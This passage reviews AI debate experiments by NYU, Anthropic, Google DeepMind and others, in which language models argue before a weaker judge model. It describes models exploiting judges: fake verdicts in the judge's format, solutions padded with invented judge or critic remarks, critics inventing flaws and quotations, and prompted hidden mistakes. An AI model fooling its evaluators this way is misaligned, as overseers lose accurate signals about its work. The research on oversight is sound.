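### The NYU group's fixed judge

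The NYU group kept its judge fixed while the debaters trained, so it had to deal with the judge's weaknesses beforehand. Samuel Arnesen described them in the group's preliminary write-up, *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024). When debaters defending the wrong answer began and ended their speeches by restating the question and their answer, an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge's error rate rose by 10 percentage points. Ending a speech with a fake verdict in the judge's own format had the same effect.

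Fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on human judges' verdicts removed both weaknesses. It also raised accuracy from 69% to 74% and lowered the Brier score from 0.29, which is worse than always answering 50%, to 0.17. The group had tried training on the correct answers, as Anthropic did, but this gave less reliable confidence levels, probably because a correct answer doesn't include a degree of confidence. Another advantage of human verdicts is that people can supply them even when nobody knows the truth.

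For the full study, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies. About 10% of the human verdicts in this data were wrong. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. After fine-tuning, the most reliable measure of the judge's confidence was the probability it assigned to each debater's name, rather than the percentage it wrote down.

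### Direct preference optimization for debate

The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 8B model already fine-tuned on earlier debates. Arnesen and colleagues trained the model further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They chose DPO because it is easier to set up and adjust than standard reinforcement learning.

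Ordinary DPO records only which response is better. Arnesen and colleagues changed it to use how much better the judge thinks a speech is, and adapted it to debates with two rounds:

1. The program chooses one side to train. In the first round, the debater on that side writes two alternative speeches and its opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the round.
2. Each version continues separately. The chosen debater again writes two alternative speeches and the opponent writes one. This produces four complete debates and three pairs of speeches to compare.
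3. The judge reads all four debates and gives its confidence in the chosen side. For a second-round speech, this confidence is the reward. Each first-round speech appears in two debates, so its reward is the average of the two.
4. The program converts the difference between two rewards into a desired preference between the speeches.
5. Training adjusts the model to bring its own preference closer to the desired one.

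The formula for step 4 is:

desired preference for speech 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7 × (reward₁ − reward₂)))

Suppose the judge's confidence is 70% and 80% in the two debates that contain one opening speech, and 50% and 60% in the two that contain the alternative. The rewards are the averages, 0.75 and 0.55, so the target preference for the first speech is about 80%. If the rewards were 0.75 and 0.74, the target would be about 52%. Ordinary DPO would use a target of 100% in both cases, even though the second difference could easily be noise.

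The model's own preference depends on how training has changed its probability of writing each speech:

model's preference for speech 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5 × (change₁ − change₂)))

Each change is the speech's current log probability minus its log probability before DPO. To reach the 80% in the example, the model must raise the ratio of the first speech's probability to the second's to about 16 times its starting value. It could do this while making both speeches less likely, so the method adds a small incentive to make the better speech more likely.

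Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, trained the model on them, and used the improved model to collect another 7,512. They then went back to the fine-tuned model and trained it on all 15,024 pairs.

They also tried a logit reward, similar to Anthropic's. On the logit scale, a rise in the judge's confidence from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so the reward gives more credit for improving speeches that would have won anyway. Debaters trained this way beat the fine-tuned model 76% of the time, but won only 42% of debates against those trained on plain confidence.

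### A small gain in accuracy

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the fine-tuned model. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy in self-play was 4 percentage points higher with the trained debater (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge had never trained on debates by these models, and the debaters' reward did not depend on the correct answers.

The p-value is surprisingly small for a test with 433 questions. If the two accuracies came from independent sets of 433 verdicts, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, and a 4-point gain could easily be chance. The test presumably has more statistical power because it uses repeated judgments of the same questions across versions of the debater. The result is good evidence of a trend within this training run, but a second run or a new set of stories could give a larger or smaller gain.

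Judge accuracy rose significantly with debater skill on both easier and harder questions. Arnesen and colleagues sorted the questions into these groups by asking the fine-tuned model which answer it would prefer to defend. It chose the correct answer 66% of the time. The judge was right on 82.5% of these questions and 65.7% of the rest.

### What the stronger baselines show

A consultant gives the judge only one side, so debate might do better just because the judge hears both. To test this, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the program averages the results. If the judge gives answer A 80% after hearing A's consultant and 30% after hearing B's, the average is 55%. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's speeches.

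These are the accuracies across all versions of the models:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy | Trend as the models improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% | None |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both sides, separately | 72% | None |
| Double consultancy | Both sides, together | 75% | None |
| Debate | Both sides, with replies | 77% | Rising |

Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate came from hearing both sides. A judge consulting a fixed model would therefore get most of the benefit of debate by asking the model to argue each side separately.

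Judge accuracy showed no trend in single consultancy, whereas Khan and colleagues found that it fell as consultants became more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in the earlier study agreed with its strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Using a judge less inclined to agree seems to have prevented the decline, but persuasive consultants still did not make the judge more accurate.

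Rebuttals do not seem to explain debate's remaining lead. In one debate about why a family was travelling through space, each debater began its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, and a judge who cannot read the story learns little from this. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model for debates with only one speech per side, and the judge was just as accurate as in the longer debates.

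When each side gives only one speech, the judge reads the same kind of transcript in debate and double consultancy, and only the models' training differs. Judges were equally accurate in both formats at the start of training. In the second half of training, every version of the debater led to higher accuracy than every version of the consultant, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. Training against an opponent therefore seems to have taught the model to write more useful speeches, even when it could not respond to that opponent.

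In the main experiment, the trained debater quoted 96% more words from the stories than the fine-tuned model did. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this change was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of what it quoted repeated the first. This may be because a debater's unsupported speech looks weak next to an opponent's well-supported one, whereas a consultant has no opponent.

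The group's preliminary experiment had been less favorable to debate. It tested 16 debaters, made from four models with four best-of-N settings each, and only one of the four models had been through DPO. Accuracy also rose in this experiment, but the rise was almost identical in debate and in double consultancy, where debaters have no opponent. Overall accuracy was also about the same in the two formats (p = 0.38). samarnesen concludes that interaction between the debaters did not cause the rise.

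The two NYU results are compatible. In the preliminary experiment, much of the variation in skill came from a better base model, more fine-tuning data and more sampling, which could improve a speech in any format. In the full study, the debaters were versions of one model at different points in its training, so any differences between debate and consultancy training were more likely to appear in the results.

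### Why the Anthropic and NYU results differ

| | Anthropic | NYU, full study |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Claude 2 | Llama 3 8B |
| Judge | Claude 2, trained during the run on correct answers | GPT-4-Turbo, trained beforehand on human verdicts |
| Speeches per side | One | Two |
| Training method | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Improved debater's win rate against the original | About 64% | 82.5% |
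| Test questions | 500 | 433 |
| Effect of stronger debaters on a given judge | No strong effect | 4-point gain |

The number of speeches is a poor explanation for the difference, because the NYU group also saw accuracy rise when each side gave only one speech. How much the debaters improved is a better explanation. The NYU group's 82.5% win rate corresponds to about 269 Elo points, compared with about 100 in Anthropic's run. If accuracy rises in proportion, by 4 points for every 269 Elo points, then 100 Elo points would raise it by about 1.5 points. A single accuracy measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the Anthropic team could easily have missed such a gain. This calculation is rough because the two groups' ratings come from different judges.

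Another difference between the debaters is that Claude 2 quoted about the same amount of text throughout its training, while the Llama model nearly doubled its quotations. If the NYU gain came mostly from quoting more, training a model that already quotes well would help the judge less. Arnesen and colleagues expect more training to raise accuracy further, but if this explanation is right, the gain could level off once debaters have learned to use evidence.

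Anthropic's changing judge may also have hidden a trend. A debater late in training had learned to persuade the judge's current version, and its arguments might have persuaded earlier versions less well. No experiment has varied the judge, the training method and the base model one at a time, so these explanations remain guesses.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, looked for the same effect on QuALITY without changing the model's weights. They started with 35 prompts, each describing a debating strategy, and held tournaments between them. After each tournament, they dropped the lower half and had a model write variations on the rest. After 20 generations with a 7-billion-parameter model, strategies with higher Elo ratings gave higher judge accuracy on new questions (r = 0.892).

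This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used only ten questions and included some strategies that Reedi and colleagues had deliberately kept bad for comparison. A very bad strategy would probably lower both the debater's rating and the judge's accuracy, so a few of them can produce a strong correlation even if the good strategies hardly differ.

### What assigned sides and two answers leave untested

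The experimenters assigned the sides, so training rewarded these debaters equally for defending true and false answers, and never for choosing the true one. Kenton and colleagues (2026) point out that these runs aimed to improve judge accuracy, not the model's own answers. Researchers could test policy accuracy on hidden texts by asking the model, before and after debate training, which answer it would prefer to defend, the question the NYU group used.

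Assigning sides guarantees that someone argues for the correct answer. After Bowman's talk, a listener suggested a format closer to peer review, in which one side defends a claim it believes and a reviewer looks for problems. Bowman replied that nobody should assume a model will pick the side it has the best evidence for, and compared debate to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect.

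QuALITY's questions always include the correct answer, so a judge who rejects one side can safely accept the other. In real use, both answers may be wrong. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that researchers have done little work on how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction. Bowman's proposal lets the judge stay at 50% if neither debater makes a complete case, but the Anthropic team left this option out of its run for simplicity. Such a rule would make it harder for a false answer to win by default, but also harder for the honest debater to win, since refuting the opponent would no longer be enough.

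Relying on a hidden text limits these experiments, because in a very long debate the debaters would eventually quote the whole story, and the judge could read it and ignore their arguments. Neither run tested training with debaters more capable than the judge, and the NYU judge was a much more capable model than the debaters.

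## Reinforcement learning against a fixed judge

In the hidden-text runs, experimenters told the debaters which answer to defend. Training could make the judge more accurate, but nobody could tell whether the model's own answers improved. In 2026, researchers changed the design so that a proposer writes its own solution to a problem, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. The judge's verdict sets the reward, but the judge is frozen, meaning that training never changes it. Training succeeds if it raises policy accuracy, the share of problems the proposer solves correctly.

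The critic is only there to improve the training signal. Commenting on their own runs, Kenton and colleagues explain that a finished model would give only the proposer's first solution. They liken the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible, whatever the facts. On this view, the critic may make false objections as long as the proposer's solutions improve. Irving and colleagues had a more ambitious goal in 2018, which was for both debaters to do best by telling the truth.

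### Google DeepMind's mathematics runs

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training runs on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic under different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the test problems alone. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was grading a stronger model.

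Each debate had four steps:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and longer critiques lost some of their reward.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique eight separate times, and votes each time on whether the final answer is correct.
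4. The votes determine both rewards.

proposer's reward = votes for the proposer ÷ 8

critic's reward = 1 − proposer's reward

If six of the eight votes favor the proposer, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. The team used the true answers only to measure accuracy, not to set the rewards.

For comparison, the team also trained the proposer on the judge's votes without a critic, and on the true answers without a judge. These were the peaks on problems that the model had not trained on:

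| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% |

The critic therefore added 2.11 points, about 45% of the 4.67-point performance gap. This percentage is imprecise because the high reference comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warns that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

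Comparing the runs at their peak accuracy also favours those without a critic. In those runs accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the team could find the peak only by checking solutions against the true answers. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop training. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important in practice than the 2-point gain, and it is the more convincing of the two results.

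### How the judge held up

To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no connection with the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong:

reliability = (A × D − B × C) ÷ √((A + B) × (A + C) × (B + D) × (C + D))

Here A is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, B the wrong ones it accepts, C the correct ones it rejects and D the wrong ones it rejects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its reliability is 0.58. After more training, the proposer has learned to write solutions that the judge accepts, and the judge now accepts 74 of the 75 correct solutions and 22 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, but its reliability drops to 0.24 because it now accepts nearly everything.

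Without a critic, reliability declined steadily while the proposer's reward kept rising. With a critic it remained stable for much longer.

One solution from the second half of a run without a critic shows the judge failing. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 was always typed first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive late in the afternoon, so the right answer is 704. The proposer then wrote at length about how clear and sound its solution was. The judge repeated the assumption and accepted the answer.

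Similarly, by 30% of the way through these runs, about 90% of solutions included remarks written as if they came from the judge or the critic. The judge's own written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one debate from a similar stage of training, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression and answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic objected in fewer than 100 words that the expression could not reach the proposer's value, because the corresponding equation had only one real root and the problem required three positive ones. The objection was correct, and the judge rejected the solution.

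Many critiques were worse than this. The usual instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it hardly ever conceded, because conceding earned no reward. It sometimes pointed out real gaps and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem, though the quibbles rarely won a majority of votes.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy fell sharply. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to anticipate every attack. A limit of 150 words reduces that advantage, but it may also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error, so the judge could miss it.

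### Why judge hacking spreads, and remedies without a critic

Exploiting a judge seems easier to learn than mathematics. The gap between the model's rewards on training problems and on new ones was small when the judge supplied the reward, and much larger when the reward came from the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the model could pick up a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere. The model began exploiting the judge sooner when it was trained on only a fifth of the problems.

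The team tried two other remedies without a critic. They showed the judge two solutions at once and asked for the better one, but the proposer exploited this judge even faster. They also made the proposer write in short numbered steps, but accuracy then peaked lower and fell faster.

Zhou found a more effective remedy in the grade-school mathematics experiments, where the judge came to approve 94% of answers although only 20% were correct. Requiring a single judge to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one reduced the share of wrong answers it approved from 71.9% to 1.2%. Rewarding the proposer with these verdicts kept that rate at zero throughout training. Adding judges helped little. A panel of models from three families still approved 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

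Zhou gives the condition for this to work. If the judge truly solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match, it approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake:

share of wrong answers approved ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy on those problems

Zhou's judge was about 93% accurate, so the limit was 7%. Google DeepMind's judge could solve only two thirds of its problems, so the limit would be about 33%, and probably higher on problems the proposer gets wrong. Such a judge would also reject many correct solutions that it could not find itself. The remedy therefore suits judges that can already do the task, which are not the judges debate is meant for.

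### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving a problem itself. A critic alone no longer protected the judge as well as before, so the team let the proposer write a rebuttal after the critique. Reliability and accuracy were highest with a rebuttal, lower with only a critique, and lowest with neither. Training against the weakened judge with a rebuttal gave almost as high an accuracy as training against the normal judge with only a critique. In preliminary runs, rebuttals had not helped the normal judge.

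The rebuttals did not make the debates more honest. With the handicapped judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including made-up quotations, and the proposer answered with emphatic and accusing language. Still, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when it read both sides. The handicapped judge was less reliable than the normal judge, but its reliability declined at about the same rate, and the team suspects that the rate of decline matters more than the level.

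In another test, they instructed the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. It did so at first, but its output sometimes revealed the instruction, for example by mentioning that the answer was supposed to be wrong. The instruction gradually lost its effect during training, and peak accuracy was close to that of normal runs, both with and without a critic. With the handicapped judge, they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. Peak accuracy was again about the same, although the critic kept inventing errors and the judge was less reliable.

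The likely reason is that it is easier to win votes by solving a problem than by hiding an error. Kenton and colleagues rightly call this a relatively mild test, because the misleading behavior came only from a prompt, though a detailed one, and the rewards directly discouraged it. They did not test a model that had learned deceptive behavior in earlier training. The method also depends on both sides trying to win. Kenton and colleagues note in their commentary that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

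### Better solutions from a worsening judge

Another team trained debaters on mathematics in 2026, and the solutions improved while the judge's performance got worse. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used set of competition questions. Qwen could already solve most of them, which Kenton and colleagues think is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

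The team compared four kinds of training: on the true answers, on the judge's verdict alone, on the verdict after one critique, and on the verdict after a critique, a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic. With the Llama judge, accuracy on new problems rose in all four, most with the true answers and least with the judge's verdict alone. The two kinds of debate fell in between.

In the longest format, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to win with unfounded objections. When a copy of Qwen3-30B judged instead, the same thing happened more slowly. That judge had classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, and the four kinds of training ended with similar accuracy.

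It may seem odd that a model could learn from such a judge. The explanation probably lies in how the training used the rewards. The proposer attempted each problem eight times, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. A judge that becomes harsher toward every attempt lowers the average too, so much of the harshness cancels out. The numbers below are invented, and assume that six of the eight attempts are correct:

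| Invented case | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | Reward for a correct attempt, compared with the average | Reward for a wrong attempt, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 50% | 80% | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| Late in training | 40% | 5% | 54% | +0.09 | −0.26 |

The judge's verdicts have become almost useless to anyone reading them, but training against them still moves the proposer toward correct solutions nearly as strongly as before. Arcadia Alignment makes the same general point, that the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts stay informative on average. The training signal would disappear if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every solution.

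That may have happened in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs without a word limit, where accuracy collapsed. Judges tend to accept too many wrong solutions without a critic and to reject too many correct ones when the critic is unrestrained. Rejecting correct solutions did less damage in the Qwen runs, perhaps because the problems were easier or because training stopped before the critic had won completely.

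The researchers who ran the Qwen experiments blame the debate rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. Google DeepMind's main format had the same two rules, yet its judge stayed reliable. A 150-word limit on critiques, a stronger judge or harder problems could each explain the difference. The Qwen results are also preliminary. They come from one run of each kind, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the judge-only comparison.

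### Best-of-N as a cheap substitute for training

In a training run, the proposer and the critic change together, so it is hard to tell which change caused a result. Arcadia Alignment separated the two effects by selecting from large pools of the models' answers instead of training the models, using the best-of-N formula given earlier. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered with a single word. The researchers used 28 questions drawn from programming contests, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They chose questions that Sonnet solved on some attempts but on no more than 60% of them.

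For each question, the proposer writes 50 solutions and the critic writes 50 critiques of each one. The judge scores every pair of solution and critique. The program uses these scores to give each solution a value, then selects among the solutions by value. It models an ordinary critic by averaging a solution's scores over all its critiques, and a stronger critic by giving more weight to the critiques that lower the solution's score most.

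With invented scores, and three critiques instead of 50, the calculation looks like this:

| Solution | Judge's scores after three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.4 |

The program rates the wrong solution higher with the ordinary critic, but rates the correct one higher with the strongest critic because one critique identifies the flaw. If no critique does, the lowest scores reflect only how convincing the critiques sound.

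Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the visual puzzles but lowered it on programming, where the proposer's win rate rose as its solutions got worse. These were the effects of changing the debate:

| Task | Adding a critic | Then adding a rebuttal | Selecting the strongest critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Higher accuracy | Higher accuracy | No detectable gain |
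| Visual puzzles | Higher accuracy | Higher accuracy | No detectable gain |
| Lean proofs | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy | No detectable gain |

Debate also did better on programming and the puzzles than letting the proposer think for longer, up to the length of the longest debate. On Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate.

On Lean proofs, rebuttals raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the judge was evidently accepting bad defenses. Whether a proof works in Lean can depend on small details that a reader cannot easily check, which may favor whoever speaks last. In Google DeepMind's runs, rebuttals helped the judge that could not reason. Arcadia Alignment's judge did not reason before answering either, so a weak judge is not enough to make rebuttals useful.

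Selecting the strongest critiques helped on some questions. On five of the ten programming questions, it favored critiques that worked out a specific case in which the program would fail. On another question, no critique could give such a case, and selection lowered accuracy.

One of the five questions asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point in a branching network. The proposer guessed a formula that gives 6 for three points in a row, starting in the middle. The right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and the walk then needs 4 more steps on average to reach the other. After a weak critique that calculated 6, matching the formula, the judge was 59% in favor of the solution. After a strong critique that calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, the judge's score fell to zero. The formula does fail in this case, so the judge reached the right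 verdict, but it didn't notice that the strong critique's calculation was wrong too.

Arcadia Alignment cautions that its substitute for training, selecting the best of 10 or 20 answers, is much weaker than a long training run and cannot show a model carrying a trick from one question to the next. To save money, the researchers also turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Without it, critics often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge may have stopped trusting them. Even with this saving, the full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 per question.

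### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In their preliminary runs with frozen critics, debate did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. Arcadia Alignment, however, got most of the benefit of debate from an untrained critic and could not detect any further gain from making the critic stronger.

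Neither result is firm. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their frozen critics. Arcadia Alignment's margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest benefit, and Arcadia says its results do not settle the question. If both results hold up, there are several ways to reconcile them.

A long training run gives the proposer time to learn what a frozen critic overlooks. Selection from a fixed pool cannot show this, because the proposer never learns anything. The explanation is plausible because a single habit spread to nearly all of Google DeepMind's judge-only solutions, and a habit that exploits a critic's blind spot could spread in the same way. *RLAC* (2025) also offers some support. In its method, the critic names one claim that is probably wrong and an outside checker tests it. The critic gets the reward if the claim is false, and the proposer gets it otherwise. On eight-sentence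 biographies, training raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%, slightly more than a method that checked every fact, and with less than a fifth as many checks. Trained critics worked better than fixed ones. But the checker used Wikipedia, so critics could not win by fooling a weak judge. The result therefore supports training the critic when someone can check its objections, which is the easier case.

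Google DeepMind's frozen critics may also have conceded too often. The critic often conceded before training, and a frozen critic would keep doing so throughout. Arcadia Alignment's instructions forbade the critic to concede. If this explains the difference between the two studies, better instructions could replace some of the training.

The critic's mathematical ability may matter too. In Google DeepMind's main runs, the proposer and the critic were one model, so learning to solve problems also made it a better critic. A frozen critic doesn't improve in this way. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does. Google DeepMind's model began training slightly behind its judge at solving the problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was well ahead of Arcadia Alignment's judge from the start. A simple experiment could test whether ability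 matters by giving the critic the proposer's latest weights but no reward for winning debates. If accuracy held up, the critic would need to improve at mathematics along with the proposer, but would not need training in persuasion.

The number of critiques also differed. Arcadia Alignment's result for the untrained critic was an average over 50 critiques, whereas Google DeepMind's judge saw one critique of each solution. In a follow-up analysis posted with Arcadia Alignment's results, averaging over more critiques had a large effect. Picking out the most damaging of the same critiques added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. A frozen critic might therefore do better in training if the judge's votes were spread over several of its critiques.

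Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge may limit what any critic can achieve. They froze the solutions and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could evidently learn to recognize errors but had trouble persuading the judge. The team suspects that the judge is either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. In either case, a stronger critic would add less than its ability to recognize errors should allow, which fits Arcadia Alignment's results.

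An untrained critic seems to be enough for picking the best of a few dozen answers. The evidence somewhat favors updating the critic during long training runs, though the benefit may only be that it keeps the critic as capable as the proposer.

Trained critics need some restraint, and a length limit is a crude one. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the *RLAC* method to questions about recorded clips. The proposer, the critic and the frozen judge all start from the same model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The critic has to quote the part of the answer it objects to, and another frozen model checks that the disputed claim comes from that passage. This check prevents the critic from winning by attacking something the proposer never wrote, as Google DeepMind's critic did with its made-up quotations. Like the quote checker in the QuALITY debates, it confirms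 only where a claim comes from, so the judge still has to decide whether the objection is right.

### An attempt at prover-estimator training

All of these runs use a simple exchange about a whole solution. The protocols with the strongest mathematical guarantees break an argument into parts, and the only training experiment with one of them failed. In that experiment, Guan and Hou trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B to play prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. The questions were about QuALITY stories, and larger AI models settled the final subclaims.

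Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60%, and the prover's rewards stayed mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the 8-billion model took four days to train for 120 rounds.

Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what a model can learn through reinforcement learning, and argue that small scale is not the whole explanation. Their data cannot support such a general conclusion. The 1-billion-parameter prover barely changed during training, so the run did not test how a model responds to those incentives. The prover had few chances to respond because Guan and Hou updated it only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in a 100-round run. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and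 the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%. The models that settled the final subclaims were also inconsistent, which made the rewards noisy.

The arguments were too short to hide a flaw in, so the experiment did not test the protocol on the problem it is meant to solve. Guan and Hou suggest making the final verdicts consistent and training the estimator to give accurate probabilities before the two models play against each other.
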